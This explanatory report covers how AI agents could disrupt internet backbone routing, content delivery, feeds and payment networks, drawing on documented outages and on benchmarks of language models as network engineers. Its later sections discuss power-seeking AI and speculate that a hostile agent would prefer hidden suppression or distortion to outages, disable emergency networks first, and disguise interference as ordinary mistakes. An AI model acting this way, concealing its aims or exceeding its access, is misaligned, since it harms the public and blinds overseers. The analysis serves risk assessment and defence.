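# Risks from AI interference with internet backbone nodes, content distribution and banking networks

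## How web pages and payments travel, and where an AI could interfere

The internet backbone consists of the large networks and exchange points that carry traffic between smaller networks. Content distribution covers the servers that keep copies of web pages close to their readers, and the feeds and search engines people use to find those pages. Banking networks carry payment orders and move the money that banks owe one another. Software does nearly all of this work, using settings that a fairly small number of engineers maintain. Companies have begun to give part of that maintenance to AI agents, which are AI models that use software tools to carry out tasks with limited or no human approval of each step.

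An AI with access to this software, authorized or not, could cause an outage, which stops the service for everyone. It could suppress chosen content or payments while the rest of the system works. It could also distort what arrives, or the order in which people see it, while the system appears to work normally. Everyone notices an outage within minutes. Someone is usually waiting for a suppressed payment and would notice it was missing, but perhaps only the author would notice a suppressed article, and nobody may notice a well-made distortion.

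Most of the evidence about such damage comes from failures and attacks that did not involve AI. These cases are still informative, because control of a given point in a network allows the same actions whether a person or an AI has it.

### The path of a news page

When a reader in Lyon taps a headline from a Chicago newspaper, her phone looks up the numerical address for the newspaper's domain name in the Domain Name System (DNS), the internet's directory. The phone sends the name to a resolver, a lookup server that her internet provider usually runs. If the resolver has no recent answer stored, it asks a root server, which refers it to the registry for names ending in ".com". The registry refers it to the servers that hold the newspaper's own records, and those return the address. Each step has a different operator, who can interfere with the lookup. A registry can delete the name, which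 takes the site offline for everyone once the stored answers expire. A resolver's operator can block one name and answer all the rest, which is how many European providers carry out court orders against pirate sites. Anyone who controls a step can also supply a false address that sends the reader to someone else's server.

To reach an address, data follows routes that networks exchange through the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP). The internet consists of tens of thousands of these networks, called autonomous systems, each run by a single operator. An autonomous system announces to its neighbours which prefixes, or blocks of addresses, they can reach through it. Each neighbour adds its own number to the path and passes the announcement on, until networks around the world have it. If two announcements cover the same address, routers follow the one with the longer prefix, which is the smaller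 block.

No single body controls routing across the internet, and BGP does not check whether a network has the right to the addresses it announces. Operators have added a database of signed records that routers can use to check where an announcement started, but some networks do not use it, and it does not verify the rest of the path. An operator can make its own customers unreachable by withdrawing their prefixes. It can also announce another network's prefix to attract that network's traffic, then either discard the traffic or alter whatever is unencrypted and pass it on.

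For a large newspaper, the address often belongs to a content delivery network (CDN), a company that delivers websites' pages to visitors from servers all over the world. The server nearest to Lyon sends a stored copy of the page or fetches a fresh one from the newspaper's own server. Engineers write a rule once, and the control plane, the software that configures the servers but does not carry the traffic, copies it to all of them, sometimes within seconds. A mistake in the rule spreads just as fast, and so would a rule that blocked one article in one country or added a line of code to every page. The control plane is the obvious place for an AI agent to interfere, since it takes commands as text and one command can reach every server.

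The reader's browser uses TLS, the encryption and identity check behind "https", to confirm that it has reached the newspaper's server. The server must present a certificate that ties a cryptographic key to the newspaper's name. A certificate authority, one of a limited number of organisations that browser makers trust, must have signed the certificate. Once the server has proved that it holds the matching key, the two sides encrypt everything they send, and the browser rejects anything altered on the way. A false address or a false route will therefore normally stop the page from loading and produce an error message, rather than show the reader a forged page.

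TLS protects the page only as far as the server that answers, though. That server belongs to the CDN, which holds a valid certificate for the newspaper's name and handles the page unencrypted, so a copy altered by the CDN still passes the TLS check. Certificate authorities can also revoke a site's certificate or issue one to the wrong party, and they rely on DNS and routing to verify who controls a name. They now repeat that verification from several points on the network, so that one false route is less likely to fool them.

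The reader first saw the Chicago story as a headline in her feed, where the platform's ranking software had scored many items for her and placed this one near the top. With a lower score, she would never have seen it and would not have requested the page. The platform alone controls the ranking. Its staff, or a system with their permissions, can drop a story, move a weaker one above it, or replace it with an inaccurate AI summary, and no error message appears. This interference is the hardest for an outsider to establish because the reader cannot compare her feed with the one she would otherwise have had.

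### The path of a bank transfer

Suppose the same reader sends her rent to a landlord who uses another bank. Her order reaches her own bank over the same kind of path, which involves DNS, BGP and TLS and often a CDN or cloud company. The bank's software checks her identity and balance, and screens the payment for signs of fraud and for names on sanctions lists. At this point the bank can halt all orders or freeze a single customer's, and an intruder in its systems could change the payee or the amount. Fraud screening commonly relies on machine learning, and a model that wrongly flags certain customers blocks their payments even when there is no attacker.

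Her bank then sends a message to the landlord's bank. Within a country, the message goes over a domestic payment network. Across borders, it usually goes through SWIFT, a Belgian cooperative owned by its member banks. The message contains only an instruction, not the money itself. SWIFT can verify that the message came from the sending bank's system, but not that anyone at the bank meant to send it, so an order forged inside the bank looks genuine to everyone further along. The network's operator can also block messages. In 2022, SWIFT disconnected several Russian banks to comply with European Union sanctions and kept carrying messages for the others.

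The next step is clearing, in which a clearing house sorts and adds up payments to establish what each bank owes. If customers of bank A send €100 million to customers of bank B, and €90 million goes the other way, the clearing house can reduce those payments to a single debt of €10 million from bank A to bank B. If clearing stops, the banks still have the payment instructions but no agreed totals. Someone able to alter the clearing file could misstate the debt.

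Settlement is the final transfer of money between the banks, usually across accounts at the central bank, which takes €10 million from A's account and adds it to B's. Most large payments skip the netting and settle one at a time. The central bank can halt settlement for every bank at once, refuse it to a single bank, or in principle make a false entry. Once a payment has settled, the sending bank cannot simply pull the money back and has to ask for it or sue. A forged order that has settled is therefore a worse problem than a genuine order that is late, because the operator can process the late one the next day.

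Payments have a safeguard that web pages lack. More than one institution records each payment, and the institutions regularly compare their records, so an altered figure shows up as a mismatch. This check doesn't catch a forged payment order, because the institutions all record the same forged payment.

The two journeys also share equipment. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (Lohn, 2025) lists what many organisations have in common: communication protocols, open code libraries, a few makers of operating systems and the same few cloud hosts. A fault in any of these can hit a newspaper and a bank at the same time, which engineers call a common-mode failure. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026), a failure-mode analysis from October 2026, distinguishes this from propagation, in which trouble in one service causes trouble in the next. Two banks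 that lose the same cloud host suffer a common-mode failure, while a bank that cannot pay because another bank has not paid it suffers from propagation. Fixing the original fault may not be enough to help the unpaid bank.

AI may make organisations' software and defences more alike. Lohn points out that if one or two models come to write most of the world's software, the same coding patterns, including bad ones, will appear in programs from otherwise unconnected companies. If a single AI system defends many networks, one weakness in it would expose them all. He also thinks the remedy could be easy, since a developer can instruct a model to vary its work. He presents all of his assessments as preliminary, and it is unclear whether AI will make organisations more alike in these ways.

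### How an AI could come to act at these points

The most ordinary way for an AI to interfere is by making a mistake after an operator gives it permission to change a live system, as when an agent carried out a deletion at Amazon's cloud business in late 2025. What the AI can break depends mostly on what its operator allows it to access. Sienicki and Sienicki give the example of an agent that can read a database but not write to it. The agent can't change the data directly, but it can still do harm if people act on its bad advice. The same would be true of an agent that reads router settings and recommends changes to a tired engineer. An agent also doesn't need to run for long to do harm, because one wrong command to a control plane can be enough.

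A person can also direct an AI to do harm. The model may then do exactly what its user wants, so making it better at following instructions would not help. For this kind of misuse, Sienicki and Sienicki ask what the user can do with the AI that he could not do without it. That test is hard to meet here because people have hijacked routes and forged payment orders with ordinary tools for years. An AI adds to the danger to the extent that it makes such attacks faster, wider, or possible for people who lacked the skill.

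Lastly, an AI could pursue an aim of its own by entering systems that nobody authorised it to use. The closest events are the 2026 intrusions, in which AI agents entered other organisations' systems without authorisation, though it may be too strong to say that those agents had aims of their own. An agent that oversteps its limits while working on an assigned task falls somewhere between an operator's error and a rogue system, and in general the boundaries between these routes are not sharp.

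*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) divides the risks differently, into four sources: malicious use, competition between developers or states, accidents within organisations, and rogue AIs. Only competition has no counterpart above. It is better seen as a reason the other three arise, since a company that fears falling behind has a motive to give its agents wide permissions early and to require as little human approval as possible.

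All of these can look alike from the network's side. In an exercise from the *Infinite Potential* series, run by the American research organisation RAND, participants played senior US national security officials responding to a global cyberattack. The organisers waited until the second turn, about a week later in game time, to tell them that uncontrolled AI agents without known motives were responsible. Attribution was one of the players' main needs. The exercise was a simulation and isn't evidence of how likely such an attack is, but the difficulty of attribution is easy to believe. Attribution matters because an operator can revoke an agent's permissions and the police can arrest a person, but neither step does much against copies of a program that nobody controls.

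### Would an AI gain by breaking the network?

Unlike an agent's error or a human attack, the third route requires explaining why an AI itself would have a motive to interfere. The best-known argument is in the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith's report *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). He considers systems that outperform people at tasks that bring power, make and carry out plans, and model what power over people and their surroundings would allow. He reasons that almost any objective is easier to reach with more resources and control, so if such a system's objective differs from what its designers intended, it will by default have a reason to gain power and keep people from taking it away. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) likewise argues that power, resources and the ability to survive improve the chance of reaching any goal.

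Carlsmith lists automated infrastructure among the things such a system could use. Other things equal, it should be easier for an AI to control than infrastructure that needs human labour, where the AI would have to pay, persuade, deceive or threaten the staff. His examples are factories, laboratories, weapons, vehicles and electrical grids. He doesn't list routers or clearing systems, but the reasoning applies reasonably well to them because they run without human labour for most of the day. He discusses banks separately, under social influence, and suggests that an AI might weaken human institutions by compromising financial institutions and the ways people share information.

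Carlsmith offers the list partly to show how many obstacles an AI would face. A break-in would have to get past the defences in place at the time, and he expects monitoring at financial institutions, among other places. He does not think success is certain. In 2021 he put the probability of an existential catastrophe by this route before 2070 at about 5 per cent, and in 2022 he raised it to more than 10 per cent. Both estimates are tentative and cover his whole chain of premises.

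An old objection, particularly strong here, is that an AI would probably not turn against people while it depends on them to maintain its servers and power supply. The forum post *Memetic Judo #2* includes this among the objections it tries to answer. Large models run on dense clusters of processors that need steady electricity, cooling and fast optical links, and single sites draw tens to hundreds of megawatts, according to *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (2026). Another forum post, *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech*, notes that humans, by contrast, can live without a grid. A post from the research group AI Impacts adds that an AI with long-term goals would put those goals at risk if it killed the people in its supply chain before it could replace them.

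These writers have human extinction in mind, but the objection applies more directly to the internet. An AI that works through the network would lose contact with its tools and any copies of itself if it brought the network down. If it pays people to do things for it, it also needs the banks to stay open. Humans are the ones with a reason to shut the internet down. Michael Vermeer, in an assessment of technical options for stopping a rogue AI, considers doing so by manipulating routes, disrupting DNS or disconnecting equipment. He finds that this could hamper the AI's spread and coordination, but that the network's redundancy would probably keep the shutdown from working fully and that society would suffer severely. Other people's reliance on the network would in effect help protect an AI that also relied on it.

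*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, describes how an AI that still depended on human labour could increase its power by covertly influencing leaders and public opinion, paying people to carry out tasks, or hacking critical infrastructure. While it remained weaker than humans, it would have reason to hide its goals. It seems to follow that selectively suppressing or distorting information would serve such an AI better than shutting a network down. Keeping a story about its activities from many readers, or delaying an alert, would do it no harm and leave the servers running, whereas an outage would set thousands of engineers looking for the cause. This inference is conjecture, and no incident has shown an AI reasoning this way about a network it depends on.

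The objection is also limited to AIs that have long-term aims and understand what they depend on. It does not rule out an agent deleting the wrong records by mistake, or an attacker telling an AI to do as much damage to a bank as possible. An AI that depends on the network as a whole could still do great harm to parts of it, since an AI running in one country loses little when another country's payment system stops.

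AI's dependence on humans may not last, either. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) models this restraint as sufficient only while the AI's dependence on humans plus what it would lose in a conflict exceeds the share of resources that humans need. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) reaches a similar result with a model of two populations. Human survival limits an AI population that relies entirely on human upkeep, and greater autonomy loosens that limit. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) is more hopeful, arguing that even a misaligned and far stronger AI does not guarantee catastrophe. It considers cases in which humans can impose sanctions on the AI, the AI must compete with rivals for human output, or the AI has no rivals. The worst case is a powerful AI with no long-term stake in humanity's future. All of this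 is theory about systems that do not yet exist, and AI that runs in data centres still depends on the people who build and repair them.

### From a mechanism to a catastrophe

Dubber and Lazar (2025), in *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure*, say that AI safety researchers describe loss of control vaguely and mostly from first principles. They say the literature shows that disaster is conceivable but leaves out the operational mechanism by which an AI with the wrong objective would cause large-scale damage. They think a government that reads such accounts may conclude that it can wait for clearer signs. The mechanism they propose is a fully autonomous military agent that plans and executes cyber operations.

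The complaint is fair to much of what precedes it. Even Carlsmith, who does list mechanisms, gives each a few sentences and calls the discussion speculative. The complaint applies less to narrower claims, such as that an agent with write access to a CDN's control plane could take down the sites the CDN serves. The mechanism in that case is familiar, but it is unclear how far the damage would go and how long it would last.

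Sienicki and Sienicki treat the initiating failure, its spread, the failure of the barriers against it and the loss of any realistic recovery as separate claims, each of which needs its own evidence. They reserve the word "existential" for human extinction, an irreversible collapse of civilisation, or a permanent loss of human influence over the future. They add that failure to recover within some period of observation does not show that recovery is impossible. By that standard, a day without card payments is evidence about dependence and speed, but very weak evidence of existential risk.

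Their accounting can be put in one line:

P(E) = p(1 − Q) + r

P(E) is the probability of a permanent outcome, and p is the probability of a civilisation-scale catastrophe. Q is the chance that, given such a catastrophe, humanity still avoids every permanent outcome, and r is the probability of reaching a permanent outcome without the catastrophe. Sienicki and Sienicki attach no numbers to the formula. It is useful mainly because it includes permanent outcomes reached without a catastrophe. A long outage of networks and banks would affect P(E) through p and Q, and Q ought to be high, since people can repair cables and reopen ledgers. Years of quiet suppression or distortion might never produce a catastrophe that anyone could date, but would affect P(E) through r by gradually reducing people's ability to see what is going on and correct it.

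Neither term can be measured directly, so Sienicki and Sienicki propose smaller quantities that can be: the chance of detecting a specified dangerous behaviour in time, the chance of stopping it once detected, and the chance of restoring service after a specified disruption. Engineers will almost certainly detect an outage but may not be able to restore service. A distorted feed or a forged payment order may go unnoticed for weeks, even if engineers could undo the damage in an hour.

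## Route announcements that cut off YouTube, Facebook and Cloudflare customers

Routing faults are unusually well documented because independent collectors store the announcements that networks exchange, and some operators publish timelines of their own mistakes. These records often show to the minute how fast a fault spread and how long engineers took to repair it. A network can cause a fault by withdrawing addresses that people still need, by announcing someone else's addresses (a hijack), or by passing genuine routes to networks that should not receive them (a route leak). The published accounts of the cases below do not mention AI, although ordinary automation set off both of the 2026 incidents.

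### A hijack: YouTube, 2008

In February 2008, Pakistan's government decided to block YouTube. When Pakistan Telecom tried to do so, it drew most of the internet's YouTube traffic to Pakistan, where the requests got no answer (Brown and Zmijewski, 2008, *Pakistan Telecom Hijacks YouTube*).

YouTube was cut off because routers follow the longer prefix when an address matches two routes. YouTube announced the block 208.65.152.0/22. An IPv4 address has 32 bits, and the number after the slash is how many leading bits all addresses in the block share. A /22 leaves 10 bits free, so the block held 2^10, or 1,024, addresses, from 208.65.152.0 to 208.65.155.255. Pakistan Telecom announced 208.65.153.0/24, a block of 256 addresses inside YouTube's. DNS listed three addresses for youtube.com, including 208.65.153.238, and all three were in the smaller block. Routers that had both routes therefore sent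 traffic for these addresses along the /24 to Pakistan, even though YouTube's own announcement stayed in place all evening.

RIPE NCC's *YouTube Hijacking*, a case study by the registry that hands out internet addresses in Europe and the Middle East, gives the timeline. Pakistan Telecom made its announcement at 18:47 UTC. PCCW Global, one of its providers, passed the announcement on, and within two minutes it had reached its widest spread among the networks that RIPE NCC monitors. YouTube's engineers took 80 minutes to respond, by announcing the same /24 themselves. Routers then had two equally specific routes and often chose the one with the shorter path, so Pakistan Telecom kept part of the traffic. At 20:18 YouTube announced the block again as two /25s, which took precedence over the /24 at every router that received them. Only 21 of the networks RIPE NCC monitors had a route for a /25,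 compared with 105 for the /24, because many operators discard anything smaller than a /24 to keep their routing tables manageable. The hijack ended at 21:01, when PCCW withdrew the routes that originated at Pakistan Telecom.

YouTube could therefore recover only some of its traffic on its own, while PCCW, which was directly connected to the network at fault, ended the problem with one change. PCCW could also have rejected the announcement in the first place, and RIPE NCC notes that suitable settings at other networks can keep such announcements from spreading. RIPE NCC's collectors record announcements but not traffic, so their data can't show how many people lost access to YouTube.

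### A leak: Cloudflare, January 2026

Whether passing on a route counts as a leak depends on who pays whom. A customer network pays a provider to carry its traffic to the rest of the internet. Peers exchange traffic between their customers, usually for free. A network that learns a route from a peer should pass it only to its customers. If it passes the route to a provider or another peer, it is in effect offering to carry traffic that nobody pays it to carry, and its links may be too small to handle that traffic.

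Cloudflare, an American company that runs one of the largest CDNs, made this mistake on 22 January 2026. Herdes and Strickx (2026) explain in *Route leak incident on January 22, 2026* that engineers wanted to stop a router in Miami from announcing some addresses of a data centre in Bogotá. The rule for outgoing announcements had let a route through if it was on the Bogotá list and of the type "internal". The change deleted the list, so the rule accepted every internal route. On that make of router, "internal" covers any route that the company's own routers pass among themselves, including routes they had learned from peers such as Meta. Herdes and Strickx admit that the change, which only removed lines, looked innocent at a glance.

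Automation applied the change to the Miami router at 20:25 UTC. Cloudflare then began telling Lumen, one of its providers, that Lumen could reach Meta through Cloudflare. Traffic for other networks entered Miami and congested Cloudflare's link to Atlanta. Filters on the router, which accept traffic only for Cloudflare and its customers, discarded about 12 gigabits per second at the peak. The network team began investigating after 15 minutes. Ten minutes later, an operator reversed the change by hand and paused the automation so it could not reapply the change. The damage was small because the leak came from a single router and involved only IPv6, the newer of the internet's two addressing systems. A similar error had caused a Cloudflare outage in 2020.

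### Withdrawals: Cloudflare, February 2026, and Facebook, 2021

Some of Cloudflare's customers bring their own IP addresses and have Cloudflare announce them. Staff had been removing these address prefixes by hand when a customer asked. In February 2026 the company tried to automate the removals as part of a resilience programme it had set up after its outages in November and December 2025 (Cloudflare, 2025).

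Tuber and Trumic (2026), in *Cloudflare outage on February 20, 2026*, trace the fault to a regular clean-up task that queried the address database for prefixes awaiting deletion. The query included the filter's name but no value, so the database returned every prefix that customers had brought to Cloudflare. The task then began deleting them. Between 17:56 and 18:46 UTC it withdrew about 1,100 of the 4,306 prefixes, or 25 per cent, and the services behind them became unreachable. At that pace it would have withdrawn all of them in a little over three hours.

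Cloudflare's engineers began responding at 18:13, after one of the company's own websites started to fail, and an engineer shut the task down at 18:46. Many customers could then restore service themselves by announcing their prefixes again from Cloudflare's dashboard. Restoring about 300 other prefixes took until 23:03, because the task had also deleted the settings that connected them to Cloudflare's services, and engineers had to send a new configuration to every machine in the network. Tuber and Trumic report that the incident lasted 6 hours and 7 minutes, but their timeline from first impact to last repair is an hour shorter.

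Cloudflare had successfully tested the steps a customer would take to remove a prefix, but not a background program changing customers' data without an explicit request. An AI agent with write access to the same database could have sent the same incomplete query, and every instruction that reached the routers would have come from an authorised source. Cloudflare (2026) planned a kind of circuit breaker that stops changes when prefixes disappear too fast or in too great a number, whatever the reason, so it would also apply to changes made by an agent. Cloudflare has since said that its programme of safer configuration changes is complete.

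Facebook's outage of 4 October 2021 was also a route withdrawal, but this fault took away the means of repairing it as well. During routine maintenance, an engineer's command meant to measure spare capacity disconnected the backbone linking all of Facebook's data centres, according to Facebook (2021). A bug in the company's tool for auditing such commands had let it through. A safety feature then made the outage worse. Facebook's DNS servers are designed to stop announcing their own addresses when they cannot reach the data centres, on the assumption that the fault is local and another server will work better for visitors. With the whole backbone down, they all stopped at once. The servers were still running, but nobody could reach them to look up an address for Facebook.

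Engineers could not reach the data centres over the ordinary network or the separate emergency one, and many of their diagnostic tools needed DNS. Snopes' *What Caused the October 2021 Facebook Outage?* (2021) reports that employees also lost company email and that their door badges stopped working. Facebook had to send people to the buildings, where strict physical security delayed them and the routers were hard to change even in person. They then had to restore services gradually, because power use at individual data centres had dropped by tens of megawatts and a sudden return to normal could have damaged electrical systems or caused new crashes. The outage lasted nearly six hours according to Reuters, as cited in the blog post *The Router Change That Deleted Facebook* (2026), but more than seven according to *Facebook outage analysis* by the network-monitoring company ThousandEyes.

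### What signed records would have stopped

In 2008, the RIPE community was still discussing digital certificates for internet addresses. Those discussions led to the Resource Public Key Infrastructure (RPKI), a database of signed records that routers can check. In each record, the holder of a block of addresses names the autonomous system that may announce it and sets the maximum prefix length.

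If YouTube had signed a record for its /22, every router that checked would have rejected Pakistan Telecom's /24 because it originated from the wrong network. If PCCW had been checking, it would have discarded the announcement at 18:47 instead of passing it on to the rest of the world. Such records must be written carefully, because if YouTube's had allowed nothing longer than a /22, routers that checked would also have rejected the /24 and /25s that YouTube announced to try to recover.

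About two thirds of routes are now signed, according to *RPKI Covers 67% of Routes*, a post by Ipregistry, a company that sells data about internet addresses. Coverage can rise quickly in individual countries. In Indonesia it rose from 66 to 90 per cent, according to *Three of the best* (2025) from APNIC, the registry for the Asia-Pacific region. These percentages count only signed routes, and signing gives no protection unless other networks check the signatures and discard routes that fail.

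Even with complete coverage, origin checks would have missed the leak of January 2026, because they confirm only where a route starts. Meta's routes still started at Meta, and the fault was in the middle of the path. The checks also cannot detect a forged-origin hijack, in which an attacker announces a false path that ends with the true owner's network number. They do not cover withdrawals either, because an operator that stops announcing a prefix makes no claim to check.

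A newer kind of record, Autonomous System Provider Authorization (ASPA), lets routers check the path. Each network signs a list of its providers, and Cloudflare's *ASPA* (2026) explains how a router uses the lists. A proper path climbs from customer to provider, may cross one link between peers at the top, and then descends from provider to customer. The router starts at the network that announced the prefix and follows the path up as long as each network could be a customer of the next. It then does the same from its own end. If the two stretches meet, overlap or leave only one link between them, the path is plausible. A larger gap means the route went down to a customer or across to a peer and then up again, which is a leak.

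In the January leak, for example, Lumen received Meta's routes from its customer Cloudflare. A route that arrives from a customer should have passed only from customers to their providers. If Meta had signed a list of its providers that omitted Cloudflare, and Lumen had checked it, Lumen could have rejected the route. The same list exposes most forged-origin hijacks, because the attacker's network is not among the victim's providers. It does not stop a provider from inventing a link to another network and advertising the false path to its own customers. *Fighting Route Leaks at Cloudflare* (2025), a set of CHI-NOG conference slides, also notes that each list applies to a whole network, so it cannot specify that a company is a provider for only some prefixes.

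ASPA is still at an early stage. In February 2026 a developer posting as alexband (2026) reported a little over 1,000 signed lists worldwide, on an internet of tens of thousands of networks. At that time only two of the five regional registries let members create the lists on their websites, though *NRO RPKI Program*, from the Latin American registry LACNIC, says all five have committed to supporting them by the end of 2026. In a June talk titled *ASPA*, RIPE NCC engineer Bruijnzeels (2026) examined about 700,000 paths leading up to networks that have no providers. On 93.7 per cent of these paths no other network had signed a list, and only 0.2 per cent passed the check in full. Few routers could perform the check, and Cisco's version was still in testing. Bruijnzeels's slide on how many operators were checking had a question mark in place of a figure.

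Besides slow vendors, operators have reason to hesitate because a network that leaves a real provider off its list risks having other networks drop its legitimate traffic. This happened on a small scale to a conference network whose upstream company had treated a carrier as a peer when the carrier was acting as its provider. Bruijnzeels thinks the check gave the right answer, and the answer was consistent with the signed lists.

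A simpler defence is for a network to attach a marker to a route, indicating that the route may be passed on only towards customers. This works only if every network leaves the marker in place, and Cloudflare's *BGP Role model* reports that two of the largest carriers were removing it.

### Language models as network engineers

Both Cloudflare incidents began with changes to rules or code that people had written or approved, and language models can now write such changes. *Benchmarking LLM-Driven Network Configuration Repair* (Protogeros, Asadli et al., 2026) names systems at ByteDance, Alibaba and Meta that already help engineers run networks. Published tests give some idea of how often the models make mistakes and whether people would catch them in time.

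Protogeros and colleagues built 231 broken networks, each with 20 to 754 nodes and one to eight faults. They took the layouts from real networks but generated the configurations, because operators keep theirs secret. Nine models had to find the faults and write a repair. The team then ran Batfish, a program that uses router configurations to calculate where each router would send traffic, and compared the result with a list of everything the healthy network had done correctly. The list specified, for example, whether traffic from a given router could reach a given prefix.

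The best model, GPT-5.2, produced a complete repair with no side effects in 25.5 per cent of cases. The team also scored partial success. Suppose 90 requirements are broken, and a model restores 60 of them but breaks 10 that had been fine. Both measures are shares of those 100 requirements, so the fix score is 60 per cent and the regression rate is 10 per cent. GPT-5.2 had a fix score of 57.8 per cent and a regression rate of 8.6 per cent. Claude 4.5 Opus fixed less, at 44.2 per cent, but also broke less, at 3.5 per cent. Gemini 3 Pro had the highest regression rate, 13.9 per cent. On a live network, Claude 4.5 Opus might well be the better choice, because a partial repair leaves an outage that engineers already know about, while a regression creates a new one somewhere else.

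These figures probably understate what a current system could do. The models date from late 2025 and were not given the results of the check before answering. They could retry only if the program could not read their answer. Protogeros and colleagues recommend feeding the results back so that the model can try again. They could count only errors that Batfish can find, and they acknowledge that such tools do not cover every protocol or model every network accurately, so some faulty repairs may have passed.

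In *RoutingBench*, Ding, Niu and colleagues (2026), several of whom work at Microsoft, tested a slightly newer model, GPT-5.4, on a narrower task. The model had to state the exact path that certain traffic would take before and after a proposed network change, and an answer counted only if both paths were right. When the prompt included every configuration file, the model reached its input limit at about 500 routers. When the model could look up information with purpose-built tools, it handled 50,000 routers in under an hour with 99.5 per cent accuracy. On connections between data centres, and on several changes at once, accuracy fell from over 90 per cent in networks of a few dozen routers to somewhat over 70 per cent in networks of thousands.

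At 99.5 per cent accuracy, an operator that analysed one change an hour would get a wrong prediction about every eight days. At 70 per cent, it would get several a day. Whether this matters depends on what other checks catch the errors. In Ding and colleagues' tests, on a server with a terabyte of memory, Batfish took more than four hours to analyse a network of 6,000 routers and ran out of memory at 8,000. The network they manage has more than 300 data centres with over 10,000 devices each. Engineers therefore check only a selection of devices, chosen from experience, and a mistake elsewhere goes undetected. Batfish's limits also weaken the benchmark's best result. For networks too large for it to analyse, the researchers had to design configurations whose effects they could work out by hand, and these may be easier than real ones.

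The tool that would catch a model's errors therefore fails at the size of network where operators most want the model's help. To avoid this problem, Hè (2026), in *Let AI Agents Translate Networks, Not Reason About Them*, proposes that the model only translate a network's records into logical rules, while an ordinary program, a solver, draws the conclusions. A second component looks for evidence from the network that contradicts each rule, and sends the rule back for repair if it finds any. In an emulated network of 515 devices, the resulting rules agreed with the network's behaviour on cases held back for testing 97.4 per cent of the time. Without this search for contradictions, agreement fell to 41 per cent, even though the rules looked plausible. When the researchers planted 50 wrong rules, the checks caught 48.

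This is good evidence that most of the benefit comes from checking, but fairly thin evidence about real networks, because the results are preliminary and the largest emulated network had 1,191 devices. The solver's conclusions are reliable only if its rules are, and a rule is kept only because no evidence has contradicted it so far. Hè argues that operators should not put autonomous agents in charge of networks end to end. The results support this for now, though Ding and colleagues' results suggest that models are quickly getting better at reasoning about networks on their own.

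Checking router settings would probably not have prevented Cloudflare's February withdrawal, because the error was in a database query that produced valid instructions to stop announcing certain prefixes. A limit on how many prefixes can be withdrawn in ten minutes would have stopped it, and enforcing that limit requires no understanding of the network. Such limits seem more useful against a mistaken or hostile agent than their simplicity suggests, provided the agent doesn't have permission to change them.

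### What one operator's routing rights would allow

What an AI agent could do with full control of one large operator's routers and address database is conjecture, but the YouTube, Facebook and Cloudflare cases limit the possibilities fairly firmly.

The agent could do the most damage to the operator's own customers. It could withdraw all their prefixes within minutes, rather than gradually as the February clean-up task did. Other networks would have to accept the withdrawals, because an operator is entitled to stop announcing addresses. The agent could cut off a single bank or newspaper just as easily if the customer's addresses had their own prefix. A hostile agent could also disable the emergency network first, doing deliberately what Facebook did by accident, so that staff would need hours to get into the buildings and regain control. Meanwhile, customers that own their addresses could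 announce them through another provider, if they had one ready.

To harm other operators' customers, the agent would need other networks to accept its announcements. How many did would depend on whose routers it controlled. A careful provider accepts only a small customer's own prefixes from that customer, so it would block a hijack launched from the customer's routers. A large carrier legitimately passes on routes for most of the internet, so its neighbours have much less basis for filtering, and ASPA would not stop it from sending false routes to its own customers. Origin checks would block the crudest hijacks of signed prefixes, but not forged paths that end with the true owner's AS number. Because so few ASPA lists are in use, such a path would still have a good chance of spreading in 2026.

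The agent could then discard or delay the traffic it attracted. It could also record who was communicating with whom, but TLS would normally keep it from reading or altering web pages and payment orders. The volume of traffic might overwhelm the agent's connection, as happened to Cloudflare's link to Atlanta. The agent could not do any of this in secret, because route collectors around the world would receive the announcements within minutes.

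The route announcements would not show who was responsible or why. In early January 2026, around the time the US captured Venezuela's leader Nicolás Maduro, a security newsletter suggested that a route leak by the country's state internet provider might have served espionage. Cloudflare's engineers found that the same provider had leaked routes eleven times since the beginning of December. In the suspicious leak, the provider had lengthened its paths, which makes other networks less likely to use them. The engineers thought carelessness was the more likely cause but could not be certain. An AI agent that wanted its interference to look like a mistake would have many real mistakes to imitate.

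Neighbouring networks can act without settling that question. PCCW ended the YouTube hijack by dropping Pakistan Telecom's routes, and any network connected to the agent's operator could drop the operator's routes in the same way. The operator's own staff would have to revoke the agent's access before repairing anything, because otherwise it could repeat each change as fast as they reversed it. Cloudflare's operator took that precaution in January by pausing the automation on one router.

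Access to one operator's routers would not be enough to bring down the internet. Every other network would keep announcing its own addresses, and routers would send traffic around the damage where other links existed. A wider failure would require the agent to control many large operators at once, or many operators to give the same faulty model permission to change their routers. The second case is the kind of common-mode failure that Lohn describes, and it requires no break-in.

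## Blocking and altering traffic in transit, in Iran and by the Great Cannon

A network operator can control what gets through without changing any route announcements if it has equipment on its lines that inspects traffic and discards or replaces some of it. Neither of the following cases required AI. Iran's government mainly discarded traffic when it cut the country off from the internet twice in 2026. In 2015, the Great Cannon, a system at China's border, replaced a small share of web traffic with an attack script.

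### Iran's shutdowns of 2026

Protests over inflation and food prices broke out in Iran in late December 2025 and grew into demands for a change of leadership. The government had cut internet access for more than five days during earlier protests in November 2019. *What we know about Iran's Internet shutdown* (Belson, 2026) reconstructs the January 2026 shutdown using data from Cloudflare Radar, which tracks how much traffic reaches Cloudflare's network from each country.

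An early sign came on New Year's Eve, when the share of web requests using HTTP/3, the newest version of the protocol for web pages, fell from up to 40 per cent to 5 per cent on IranCell's mobile network. TCI, another large provider, showed a similar decline over the next few days. MahsaNet, a group that opposes censorship in Iran, thought the change could indicate severe filtering and whitelisting (blocking everything except approved destinations). This is plausible because HTTP/3 is harder for filters to inspect, and a browser that cannot use it falls back to an older version.

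At 11:50 UTC on 8 January, Iranian networks stopped announcing 98.5 per cent of their IPv6 addresses. Total traffic held up for several more hours, then fell by nearly 90 per cent between 16:30 and 17:00 and was effectively zero by 18:45. Several universities regained a connection for a few hours the next day, though Belson says it is unclear whether this was intentional. Traffic did not recover properly until 27 January.

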